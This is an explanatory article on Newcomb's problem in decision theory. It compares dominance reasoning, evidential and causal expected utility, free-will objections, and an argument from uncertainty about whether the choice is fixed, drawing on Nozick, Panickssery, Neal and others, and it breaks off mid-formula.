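# Newcomb's problem when the choice may already be fixed: the dominance argument for trying to take both boxes

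## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do people disagree about it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what a predictor expected the agent to do. Philosophers have argued ever since over whether the agent should take both boxes or only the second. They disagree mainly about what makes a choice rational. The dispute also touches on free will, because if the predictor is seldom wrong, the agent's choice may be as settled as the contents of the second box. One argument for trying to take both boxes starts from that possibility.

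### The problem and its payoffs

The predictor first forms an expectation about what the agent will do. If it expects the agent to leave the $1,000, it puts $1,000,000 in the other box; if it expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves that box empty. The agent then chooses, knowing these rules but not what the predictor expected. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, still told the problem this way two decades after he first published it. Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column for *Scientific American*, printed a version by Nozick that closes a loophole by also keeping the box empty if the predictor expects the agent to let a random event decide.

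In Nozick's original the agent could see into neither box. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, like many other writers, make the $1,000 box transparent, which is easier to picture and leaves the structure alone. One-boxing then means taking only the opaque box, and two-boxing means taking the opaque box and the transparent one. There are four possible results:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
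|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is reliable but need not be perfect. Nozick asked only that the agent have enormous confidence in it, and he suggested imagining it as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to test a theory of human psychology. Later, Schmidtz and Wright set the confidence at 90%, and Sandgren and Williamson set it at 99% in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020).

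A one-boxer reasons that the opaque box will almost certainly contain $1 million if the agent takes only that box, and will almost certainly be empty if the agent takes both. A two-boxer reasons that the million is already there or already absent, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. Of the first 148 readers who sent an attempted solution to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the other 22 thought that the set-up was impossible or contradicted itself. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where 39.0% chose two-boxing and 31.2% chose one-boxing.

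### Dominance

The two-boxer's argument relies on the dominance principle. One option strictly dominates another if it does better in every state of the world. It weakly dominates if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, states the principle that if one act strictly dominates another, a rational agent prefers the dominant act.

If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns of the table, so it strictly dominates one-boxing. The agent can reach this conclusion without any opinion about whether the box is full.

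If the agent could see into neither box and the predictor removed the $1,000 whenever it put in the million, two-boxing would only weakly dominate one-boxing. The two would tie at $1,000,000 in the left column, and two-boxing would still win by $1,000 in the right. Weak dominance is also the relevant form for the argument from doubt about whether the choice is open, since that argument treats a choice already fixed as a tie.

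A two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is right. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to the magazine mistakenly thought that two-boxers hope to outwit the predictor, and pointed out that the predictor would have foreseen the dominance argument too. Nozick replied that two-boxers agree with this.

### When dominance misleads

Titelbaum also warns that the dominance principle gives very bad advice in some decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an everyday example. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study.

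Suppose, for illustration, that a pass is worth 100 and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Not studying then gives 100 with a pass and 0 with a fail, while studying gives 90 and −10, so not studying strictly dominates. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 30% to 80%, it is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 10 = 70 on average, while not studying is worth only 0.3 × 100 = 30. Her mistake was to treat passing or failing as independent of whether she studies.

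Newcomb's problem has a similar trap, because there is more than one way to divide up the states. Schmidtz and Wright set the usual table beside another, in which the columns stand for the predictor being right or wrong:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This table has the same four payoffs, but neither option dominates. If the predictor is probably right, one-boxing looks like the obvious choice. A dominance argument therefore needs a rule for which table to use. The exam example suggests using a table whose states don't depend on the act, but "depend" can mean two things.

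A state is *probabilistically* independent of the agent's options if learning which option the agent takes would not change how likely the state is. It is *causally* independent if nothing the agent does helps to bring it about or prevent it. Passing the exam is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of what the student does, so everyone agrees that the student reasons badly. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice, since the predictor has finished its work, but they are not probabilistically independent, since two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty. The two-boxer's argument therefore stands if dominance requires only causal independence, but it is as bad as the student's if dominance requires probabilistic independence. *Timeless Decision Theory* includes the causal condition in the dominance principle when setting out the two-boxer's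 case: prefer A to B if A is better given X and better given not-X, *provided* that the choice cannot causally affect X.

In his 1969 essay, Nozick stated the probabilistic version and then rejected it because of a case that he retold in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful hereditary disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards scholarly life. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice changes what he should believe about his father, but it cannot change who his father is, so he gives up the career he prefers without lowering his risk of the disease.

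This is probably the best argument for the causal reading, but it does not settle the matter, as Nozick noted. Whatever makes the baseball case clear and the boxes hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers a parallel case should therefore explain why the hard case feels harder, and so should one-boxers. One of them had written that the problem is equivalent to one in which the human moves first, in full view of the predictor. Nobody doubts what to do in that game, but whether Newcomb's problem is equivalent to it remains in question.

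Schmidtz and Wright agree with Nozick's principle but add a qualification about ignorance. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on the contents. If they could not rule out some influence, they would take one, because the possible loss is so much larger than $1,000. They compare this to R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, with no causal link from one to the other. If that were true, a person who enjoys smoking would have no reason to stop, but someone unsure whether it is true has an excellent reason to. But this advice is for an agent who is unsure of the causal structure, and Newcomb's problem in its usual form leaves no such doubt.

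### Two formulas for expected utility

Decision theorists have turned the disagreement about dominance into two rival theories. Both rank options by expected utility, which is the average of how good an option's possible outcomes are (their utilities, written u), weighted by probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by how good the world can be expected to be, given that the agent takes them. Richard Jeffrey gave it its standard form in the 1960s. Each state S is weighted by its probability *given the act* A:

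EDT(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they can be expected to bring about. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, the weights attach to dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full statement of how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does, including everything that the agent cannot influence:

CDT(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × u(A & Kᵢ)

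The agent weights each dependency hypothesis K by its unconditional probability, not its probability given option A. The weights are the same for every option because choosing an option does nothing to make one hypothesis true rather than another. Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. In one, the box is full, so one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing would yield $1,001,000. In the other, the box is empty, so one-boxing would yield $0 and two-boxing would yield $1,000.

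Now let the predictor be 99% accurate, and let utility be measured in dollars. Accuracy here has to mean that, whichever option the agent takes, the probability that the predictor expected it is 0.99. (Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with noticing that this does not follow from a record of 99% of one-box *predictions* coming true.) The evidential formula gives:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
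- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For the causal formula, let p be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the opaque box is full:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is:

| Credence that the box is full | CDT value of one-boxing | CDT value of two-boxing |
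|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The top and bottom rows show that the two theories agree about the value of the option an agent expects to take but disagree about the one it passes up. An agent almost certain that it will two-box should have a credence of about 0.01 that the box is full, so the causal and evidential formulas both value two-boxing at about $11,000. For an agent almost certain that it will one-box, both formulas value one-boxing at about $990,000. The theories therefore agree about how much each kind of agent can expect to receive, including the awkward fact that one-boxers end up richer. But for the confident two-boxer, one-boxing is worth $990,000 by the evidential formula and only about $10,000 by the causal one.

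This conflict arises even if the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. If its accuracy is *a*, then by the evidential formula one-boxing is worth *a* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *a*) × $1,001,000 + *a* × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *a* × $1,000,000. The two are equal when 2,000,000 × *a* = 1,001,000, or *a* = 0.5005. An evidential decision theorist should therefore one-box with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. Many of the magazine's readers worked out the same figure. As Nozick noted, it assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and the threshold changes if that is false. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers might disagree only because they value money differently. Nozick answered that two people could make the same choices among all the ordinary gambles that decision theorists use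 to measure such values, and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

At the other extreme, with a perfect predictor, the evidential expected values are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Some philosophers think one-boxing is then plainly right, since the choice seems to be between a million dollars and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists answer that perfect prediction makes no difference, because a one-boxer who got the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

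### Free will and determinism

Some readers rejected the problem on other grounds. They argued that if the predictor can foresee decisions almost every time, then people have no free will and so make no choices, yet the problem asks for a choice. Three terms help in judging this objection. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one course of later events. Compatibilism is the view that people can choose freely even if determinism is true. Libertarianism is the view that people have free will, that determinism would rule it out, and that determinism is therefore false. It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name, for which Nozick is better known.

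Sandgren and Williamson note that many compatibilists would say a person is *able* to accept a bet even if the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't, perhaps because of what she would do if she chose differently. In that sense, an agent in front of the boxes could have a real choice even if only one act can follow from the past. Libertarians hold that at least some choices are open in a stronger sense, meaning that nothing before the moment of choosing has settled them. An agent that does not know whether determinism is true cannot be sure that its choice between one box and two is open in this sense.

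## How does the argument from uncertainty run?

An agent with this doubt might still conclude that it should try to take both boxes. If its choice is already fixed, nothing it tries will change what it gets. If its choice is open, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. This version of the argument comes from a debate in late 2025 on the online forum LessWrong. Panickssery laid out most of its parts in a post of 1 November, *Decision theory when you can't make decisions* (2025), and put them together in a comment underneath.

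### Panickssery's post and her reply

Panickssery thinks that Newcomb's problem looks like a paradox only because people assume a free choice that the set-up rules out. She argues that if a predictor can predict an act better than chance, the agent has no freedom over that act. Asking what the agent should choose is then as confused as asking what an already wired circuit should output.

Panickssery's test for a lack of freedom requires that the predictor be able to beat chance *however hard the agent tries to prevent it*. In her first example, someone correctly predicts that a friend will get up the next morning. This doesn't count against the friend's freedom, because she wasn't trying to prove him wrong. In the second, he bets her $100,000 that he can predict a day ahead, with more than 75% accuracy over a month, which side of the bed she will get out of. If he wins, Panickssery concludes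 that the friend was not freely choosing the side, since she couldn't make herself unpredictable even with that much money at stake. The test applies to one act at a time and leaves open whether anyone has free will in general.

The post then splits Newcomb's problem into two cases. An agent with free will should two-box. If the predictor expected one-boxing, the agent can trick it, and if it expected two-boxing, the agent may as well take the $1,000. An agent without free will has no decision to make, though it should be glad if it turns out to be the one-boxing kind. Panickssery recommends committing to one box beforehand if possible, but argues that anyone who turns out to be free when facing the boxes, perhaps because someone lied about the predictor or because they are the only free person in the universe, may as well take the extra money.

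The uncertainty argument appears in the comments. A commenter objected that an algorithm can choose even if its result is predetermined. Panickssery answered that decision theory needs a stronger notion of choice, in which the agent could still take another option until it decides. She added that someone even slightly unsure whether they are carrying out a predetermined algorithm can still apply her reasoning. If an algorithm has predetermined their act, it doesn't matter what they feel they are choosing. Otherwise, they should do whatever improves their current position, which means taking both boxes.

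This reply goes further than the post. In the post, an agent without free will has no options to compare, whereas in the reply the same agent has two equally good options. A dominance argument needs the reply's description because a tie counts as "at least as good", but the argument doesn't apply when there is no decision.

The reply also needs an agent that thinks its choice might be open. According to the post, the usual version of Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent isn't free. An agent that accepted both this claim and the usual description of the predictor would be certain that its choice was not open. The argument is therefore for an agent that is less certain, which may doubt Panickssery's test, the predictor's powers, or its own similarity to the people whom the predictor got right before.

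The agent in the uncertainty argument doubts only whether the act is still up to it. Schmidtz and Wright advised taking one box because of a different doubt, about whether the choice might influence the contents of the boxes.

### Which question is the agent answering?

Several replies in the thread concern what decision theory is for. Panickssery distinguishes the question of which option to pick, given the options an agent faces at a certain time, from the question of which algorithm the agent would prefer to be running at that time. She thinks that Newcomb's problem is about the first question, and that picking an algorithm would amount to making a commitment before the problem begins, which the rules don't allow. She grants that on some level people are atoms following the laws of physics, but thinks this is the wrong level for decision theory, which should describe how an agent considers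 its available options and picks the best one in the moment.

She also grants that a hard-coded one-boxer does better than a hard-coded two-boxer, and says that nobody in the debate denies it. A critic who points out that one-boxers end up richer therefore doesn't answer her argument unless they also show that the agent facing the boxes can still affect whether it is a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

*Does dissolving Newcomb's paradox matter* (2025), a response to her post, accepts that the paradox can be dissolved in this way but doubts that doing so achieves much philosophically. Panickssery replied that she basically agreed. She wrote that people reach conflicting conclusions depending on what they take the goal of decision theory to be, and that on LessWrong they often switch goals without noticing. This seems right as a description of the forum debate. The dependence on goals also limits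 what the uncertainty argument can establish, since the argument covers only what to try to do in front of the boxes, not what sort of agent it would be best to be.

### A prisoner's dilemma among people sorted by personality

The post includes a second example with the same structure. An algorithm observes people for many years and sorts them by personality into groups of cooperators and groups of defectors. It is known to be very accurate. Each group then plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a selfish reason to defect although everyone does better if all cooperate. The players can't talk to one another. If everyone cooperates, each gets $100. If some defect and some don't, each defector gets $200 and the others get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything. For a single player, the payoffs are:

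| | Everyone else cooperates | The others are mixed | Everyone else defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Defect | $200 | $200 | $0 |

Defecting only weakly dominates cooperating, because a player in a group of defectors gets nothing either way. Panickssery says that defecting gets a player strictly more money, but her own description of the two cases shows the weaker result. A free person whom the algorithm classified as a cooperator can "just decide" to defect and collect $200, while one classified as a defector has nothing to lose by defecting. She thinks that anyone who replies that the algorithm would have predicted the last-minute switch is imagining people who cannot change in the moment and so have no free choice.

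The case for cooperating is that cooperators leave with $100 and defectors with nothing. Evidential decision theory supports cooperating, but the predictor must be more accurate here than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the other members of the player's group all do the same thing, and with probability *a* they do what the player does. Cooperating is then worth *a* × $100 and defecting (1 − *a*) × $200, and the two are equal when *a* is two-thirds. In Newcomb's problem the threshold was 50.05%, because $1,000 is so small compared with $1 million.

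The sorted dilemma is a useful model of the uncertainty argument because both have a gain in one case and a tie in the other, but the ties have different causes. In the dilemma, a free player in a group of defectors can do either act, and both yield nothing. In the uncertainty argument, the two acts would yield different amounts, and the tie arises because the agent will do the same act whatever it tries. This tie depends on a claim about agency that the dilemma's payoff table does not require.

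### Huemer on causing a goal

Panickssery cites *The Solution to Newcomb's Paradox*, a post by the philosopher Michael Huemer, for the claim that a free agent should two-box. Huemer holds that having a goal gives a person a reason to cause it to be satisfied, but not in itself a reason to produce evidence that it will be. Nozick's man who chooses baseball over scholarship makes the mistake of pursuing such evidence, since his choice gives him good news about his genes without improving his health.

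Huemer also gives a way to calculate expected utility that respects this difference. Because nobody can change the past, the agent should work out how well each option would do given each possible past, then average the results, weighting each past by the agent's credence in it. This is in effect the causal formula, with possible pasts in place of dependency hypotheses, so two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the weights. Huemer can therefore say that the method always preserves the results of dominance reasoning.

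Panickssery's one reservation is that talk of causing a goal to be satisfied already presumes freedom of choice. The uncertainty argument can be read as a way to fix this. It follows Huemer's method but uses a longer list of possible pasts, including some that leave the agent's choice open and some that have already settled it.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

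1. The agent's choice is either fixed or open, and the agent is not certain that it is fixed.
2. If the choice is fixed, the agent gets the same amount whatever it tries to do.
3. If the choice is open, the agent does what it tries to do, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the predictor expected.
4. Therefore, trying to two-box weakly dominates trying to one-box.
5. If one option weakly dominates another, and the agent has some credence in a state where it does better, the agent should prefer it.
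6. Therefore, the agent should try to two-box.

Trying to do an act means forming the intention to do it and carrying that intention through, whether or not the act follows. Panickssery writes of what an agent feels it is choosing, but "trying" is clearer because an agent can't be advised to have a feeling.

There are four states to consider. If the choice is open, the opaque box may be full or empty. If it is fixed, the agent may be fixed to one-box or fixed to two-box. Assuming for simplicity that the predictor is always right about fixed choices, the payoffs are:

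| | Open, box full | Open, box empty | Fixed to one-box | Fixed to two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Try to two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Trying to two-box pays $1,000 more than trying to one-box in both open columns and the same in both fixed columns, so it weakly dominates. If the predictor sometimes erred about fixed choices, the table would need more columns, such as one where an agent fixed to one-box finds the box empty, but by the second premise the two rows would still tie there.

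Two of the cells describe rather odd events. An agent fixed to one-box that tries to two-box must fail, although lifting a second box is easy. Perhaps it changes its mind at the last moment, or its arm doesn't move as intended. An agent fixed to two-box that tries to one-box must somehow pick up a box it meant to leave. The argument needs these cells because it relies on a doomed attempt having the same payoff as an attempt to make the fixed choice.

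### How much is trying worth?

Let q be the agent's credence that its choice is open. Let r be its credence that the box is full if the choice is open, and s its credence that it is fixed to one-box if the choice is fixed. The expected values are:

- Trying to one-box: q × r × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × [s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000]
- Trying to two-box: q × (r × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − q) × [s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000]

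The parts in square brackets are the same, and so are the terms for the million in the open states. Subtracting one line from the other leaves:

Expected gain from trying to two-box = q × $1,000

So an agent that is 1% confident its choice is open gains $10 on average by trying to two-box. If r and s are both one half, trying to one-box is worth $500,495 and trying to two-box is worth $500,505. Changing r or s changes both totals but not the $10 difference between them.

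| Credence that the choice is open (q) | Expected gain from trying to two-box |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 |
| 0.01 | $10 |
| 0.0001 | $0.10 |
| 0 | $0 |

The predictor's record probably keeps q small. Suppose that the predictor is always right about fixed choices and does no better than a coin toss on open ones. If a proportion q of its past cases were open, its accuracy is 1 − q/2. A predictor that is right 99% of the time therefore met open choices in only 2% of cases, and an agent that regards itself as typical should expect to gain $20. For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the figures are 20% and $200. An agent may think that it is special, like the one free person in Panickssery's example, but the predictor's record is no evidence of that.

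The argument holds even if the gain is small, as long as the two rows tie in the fixed states, but a small gain makes it fragile. At q = 0.01, an attempt would not be worth making if the effort or regret outweighed the expected gain of $10.

The derivation's most important assumption is that the agent gives each state the same weight whichever option it is evaluating, as causal decision theory does for anything the agent cannot influence. An evidential decision theorist would first ask whether trying to two-box is evidence of being fixed to two-box. Because the two fixed columns differ by $999,000, even weak evidence could matter more than $10.

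The derivation also assumes that attempts succeed whenever the choice is open. If an attempt succeeded only with probability t, and otherwise led to the other act, the gain would shrink to q × (2t − 1) × $1,000, which is still positive if attempts succeed more often than they fail. The amounts treat utility as proportional to money, but the recommendation requires only that the agent prefer more money to less. The predictor's accuracy can affect the calculation only through q.

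### How this differs from the ordinary dominance argument

In the ordinary argument, two-boxing strictly dominates whatever the agent believes about the predictor. The uncertainty argument establishes only weak dominance, so its result depends on the agent's beliefs. If q is zero, the two attempts are equally good and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. A causal decision theorist who already accepts the ordinary argument gets a weaker conclusion from the new one, with an advantage of $10 instead of $1,000.

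In return, the causal theorist can answer a sceptic who objects that the ordinary argument compares two acts of which only one is possible. On the sceptic's view, if the agent is fixed to two-box, there is no fact about what it would earn by one-boxing today, or at least none that could guide it. Treating *trying* as the option avoids this difficulty if an agent can try to do what it is fixed not to do. It may not be able to, since whatever fixed the act may also have fixed the attempt.

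The argument's greatest attraction is that it seems to apply to one-boxers too. Most of them one-box because their act is evidence about the contents of the box. But if nothing before the moment of choosing has settled the act, the predictor apparently had no basis for its prediction, which would then be uncorrelated with what the agent does. The probability that the box is full would be r whether the agent takes one box or two. Putting r into the evidential formula gives r × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and r × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing, as in the causal formula, so evidential decision theory would also recommend two-boxing in the open case. If the second premise is true and the fixed case makes no difference, a one-boxer has no reason left to try to one-box.

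This reasoning has a gap, because an act can be unsettled and still be fairly predictable, as Panickssery's own example of getting up in the morning shows. By her test, a successful prediction counts against freedom only if the agent was trying to defeat it, and one-boxers want the predictor to foresee their choice, since that is how they get the million. If the predictor could tell which way free agents were leaning and was right more than 50.05% of the time, evidential decision theory would recommend one-boxing even when the choice was open. One-boxers are therefore bound only if open choices are unpredictable, or very nearly so, which is not among the premises above.

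### Assumptions open to challenge

A critic could question any of the following:

- An agent facing a reliable predictor has reason to think that its choice may be fixed, and an open choice would be one that the predictor could not foresee.
- An agent whose choice is fixed will do the same thing whatever it concludes. This is true of a choice fixed regardless of deliberation. A choice may also be fixed *through* deliberation, so that different reasoning would have gone with a different act, and then the second premise looks false.
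- Trying to two-box tells the agent nothing about whether it is fixed to one-box or to two-box.
- The agent can deliberate about what to try while believing that the act, and perhaps the attempt as well, may already be settled.
- States in which the choice is fixed belong in the decision table at all, as ties, when one of the two acts is impossible in each of them.
- It makes no difference *what* fixed the choice, even if it was a commitment that the agent made earlier for good reasons.

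## Does being predictable mean that the choice is already fixed?

The main reason an agent suspects that its choice is fixed is that the predictor is so often right. But a predictor can do much better than chance even with choices that nothing has settled, and Newcomb's problem arises even if the predictor has very little skill. Panickssery's test, on which an agent lacks freedom over an act if it can't stop others from predicting it better than chance, suggests instead that a predictor can foresee fixed choices but not open ones.

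### What the bet about the bed would show

Panickssery's bet about the side of the bed is the best case for her test. The friend can easily defend herself by tossing a coin each morning and following the result. To pass the 75% mark, the predictor would then need to guess at least 23 of 30 coin tosses correctly, and the chance of that is about 0.26%. If the friend loses, either she didn't think of using a coin or something kept her from following it. In the second case, it is fair to say she lacks control over the pattern of her choices.

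But it doesn't follow that anything had settled the side before she woke up on any particular day. Suppose that each morning, given everything that has happened until then, there is an 85% chance that she gets out of bed on the left. A predictor who says "left" every day would win the bet about 93% of the time, even though both sides were open every morning. The test detects a tendency that she can't get rid of, which is compatible with each act being open.

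A choice can also be fixed without being predictable. If determinism is true, every choice is settled in advance, including those that nobody could foresee. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a person whose choice between one box and two depends on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. The past might have settled whether the lead would break, but a predictor who had studied only the person's character would not know.

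### Predictable because of its reasons

People are also predictable when others know their reasons. Someone offered a choice between $10 and $20 will take the $20, and a bystander can predict this without showing that anything constrains the choice. The person could take the $10 to prove the bystander wrong, but they have no reason to.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a recollection that Neal quotes, says he at first found it obvious that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and assumed that almost everyone would. If so, a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting two boxes. Stalnaker was wrong about how people choose, but if he had been right, the predictor would have been reliable knowing only that an agent could follow a simple argument.

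Panickssery's test allows for such cases, since it counts only predictions that the agent is trying to defeat. But this makes the test hard to apply to Newcomb's problem. In the bed bet, being unpredictable is worth $100,000. In front of the boxes it is worth nothing in itself, because defying the prediction gains $1,000 if the prediction was one-boxing and loses $1,000 if it was two-boxing. A record of 99 correct predictions in 100 therefore comes from people who were trying to get money, and is little evidence of how the predictor would do against people trying to beat it. By Panickssery's own criterion, the people in that record may all have chosen freely.

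### Likely without being settled

In one of Neal's examples, every participant chooses with a randomising device whose result the predictor can't foresee. Half set it to pick one-boxing with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time, even though no choice is fixed until the device produces its result.

Neal points out a flaw in the example as a version of Newcomb's problem. A participant who knows her device's setting can work out what the predictor expected, so her act gives her no further evidence about the box. But people rarely know their own tendencies in this way. If the participant didn't know which group she belonged to, one-boxing would again be evidence that the box was full, with a probability of 80%.

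Causal and evidential decision theory disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so their conflict does not depend on choices being fixed, or even nearly fixed. An accuracy of 80% is far more than the puzzle requires. At 60%, the evidential formula gives an expected $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy, whereas Neal expects that many people would still take one.

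### A predictor that someone could build

Neal then describes a Newcomb's problem that a person with enough money and few scruples could stage. The predictor sorts people by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give 16 categories. It would be a strange coincidence if one-boxing were equally common in all of them, and the predictor only needs to learn the rate in each.

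It does so by deceiving people. It tells a sample from each category that they are facing a predictor of a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to vouch for this, and watches what they choose. If their choices don't allow it to reach the accuracy it announced, it announces a lower figure to a new sample, and repeats this until the announced accuracy matches the accuracy it can reach. After that it can tell participants the truth.

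A small example with two categories shows how little the predictor has to know about anyone:

| | Share of the population | Members who one-box | How often the predictor expects one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Smaller category | 20% | 55% | 100% |

If the predictor always went with the majority in each category, it would correctly predict 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both groups, it predicts one-boxing for some randomly chosen members of the larger category, which makes its accuracy 77.0% for each group. Yet members of the smaller category split 55 to 45, so the predictor's information is far from settling what any one of them will do.

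Some experimental evidence supports the idea that ordinary information would be enough. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, after a series of prisoner's dilemmas, that a computer program had used their answers to predict their choice in a Newcomb's problem with small stakes. No such program existed, but a simple rule applied afterwards to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since the same 40 people were used both to choose the rule and to test it. Even so, its accuracy could fall by almost 20 percentage points and still be above 50.05%.

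A harder requirement is that each participant should believe the predictor's general accuracy applies to them. People who know their category and how the predictor treats it know how likely the box is to contain the money before they choose. Their choice then gives them no new evidence about its contents, so evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor can avoid this by keeping its categories secret or by using facts that people don't know about themselves, such as gene variants.

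Neal also calculated how confident participants should be that the prediction was right if they know their category but have no idea how its members tend to choose. With two categories and a predictor that is 70% accurate, their confidence should mostly be between 62% and 73%. It can fall to 29% for someone with definite opinions about how people in each category choose. Neal regards this kind of private knowledge as the main threat to the scheme. He claims only that a working version is easy to imagine, which is enough to show that a Newcomb's problem doesn't need a predictor with mysterious powers.

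### One prediction for everybody

In Neal's "impersonal" version, the predictor estimates, without examining the participants, what proportion of some population would one-box. It fills the opaque box for every participant if the majority would one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty for all of them. Participants know how large the majority is but not which choice it would make.

Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto and the majority is 80%. A participant who sees herself as a typical Torontonian, and who thinks at first that either majority is equally likely, should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is

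(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same calculation, the probability of a two-boxing majority is 0.8 if she takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box and causal decision theory recommends taking two, as in the original problem. Here, the predictor's good guess about Toronto would be an odd reason to suspect that her choice was already fixed.

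The impersonal version also avoids the awkward result that one-boxers end up richer. Either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each treats their own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

### The case for taking both boxes

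Neal uses the impersonal version as a step towards two-boxing in the original problem. He begins with a variant of Fisher's hypothesis in which a lesion replaces the gene. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. He then supposes that everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke, and that the lesion works by influencing which rule people use to make decisions. This is closer to Newcomb's problem, where the participants all want money but differ in how they reason about getting it. He thinks smoking is still the right choice.

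In Newcomb's problem, some set of shared causes, which might include upbringing, genes, or a book that many people in the town have read, links the participant's choice to the choices from which the predictor learned. Neal argues that if the participant knew exactly how these causes worked, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true for every possible set of causes, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know which set is the real one. He suggests that people find this hard to see because there are too many possible sets to imagine one by one, whereas a lesion is either there or not.

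Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, rejects this step. Replying to a similar argument in a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed says that an agent faces different problems before and after it learns about the causes. Its act is a symptom of what is in the box only before it learns about them, so different choices can be rational at the two times. Neal answers that this attitude would lead a person to pay for a test for the lesion even though she would smoke whatever the result, which seems to him clearly irrational.

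That is an effective reply to anyone who shares his intuition about the test. But the argument from all possible causes is the ordinary dominance argument with more columns, so a one-boxer who rejected the two-column version can reject this one too. The impersonal version has more force because it denies one-boxers their usual claim that they end up richer, though that claim is still true in the original problem.

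Neal switches to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is close to 100%. He thinks that only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts could predict so well, and that such a simulation would be conscious. If so, a participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. Suppose she gives each a probability of one half and wants the real person to get the money. One-boxing then loses $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, an average gain of $499,500. He counts this as ordinary causal reasoning, since a simulated participant's choice determines what goes into the box. The advice depends on a contested view of consciousness, which the category scenario does not require.

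### Two games and two kinds of freedom

Other writers think that the dispute persists because the story doesn't say what kind of freedom the agent has. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. Probability theory allows their joint probability to be split in two ways:

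P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

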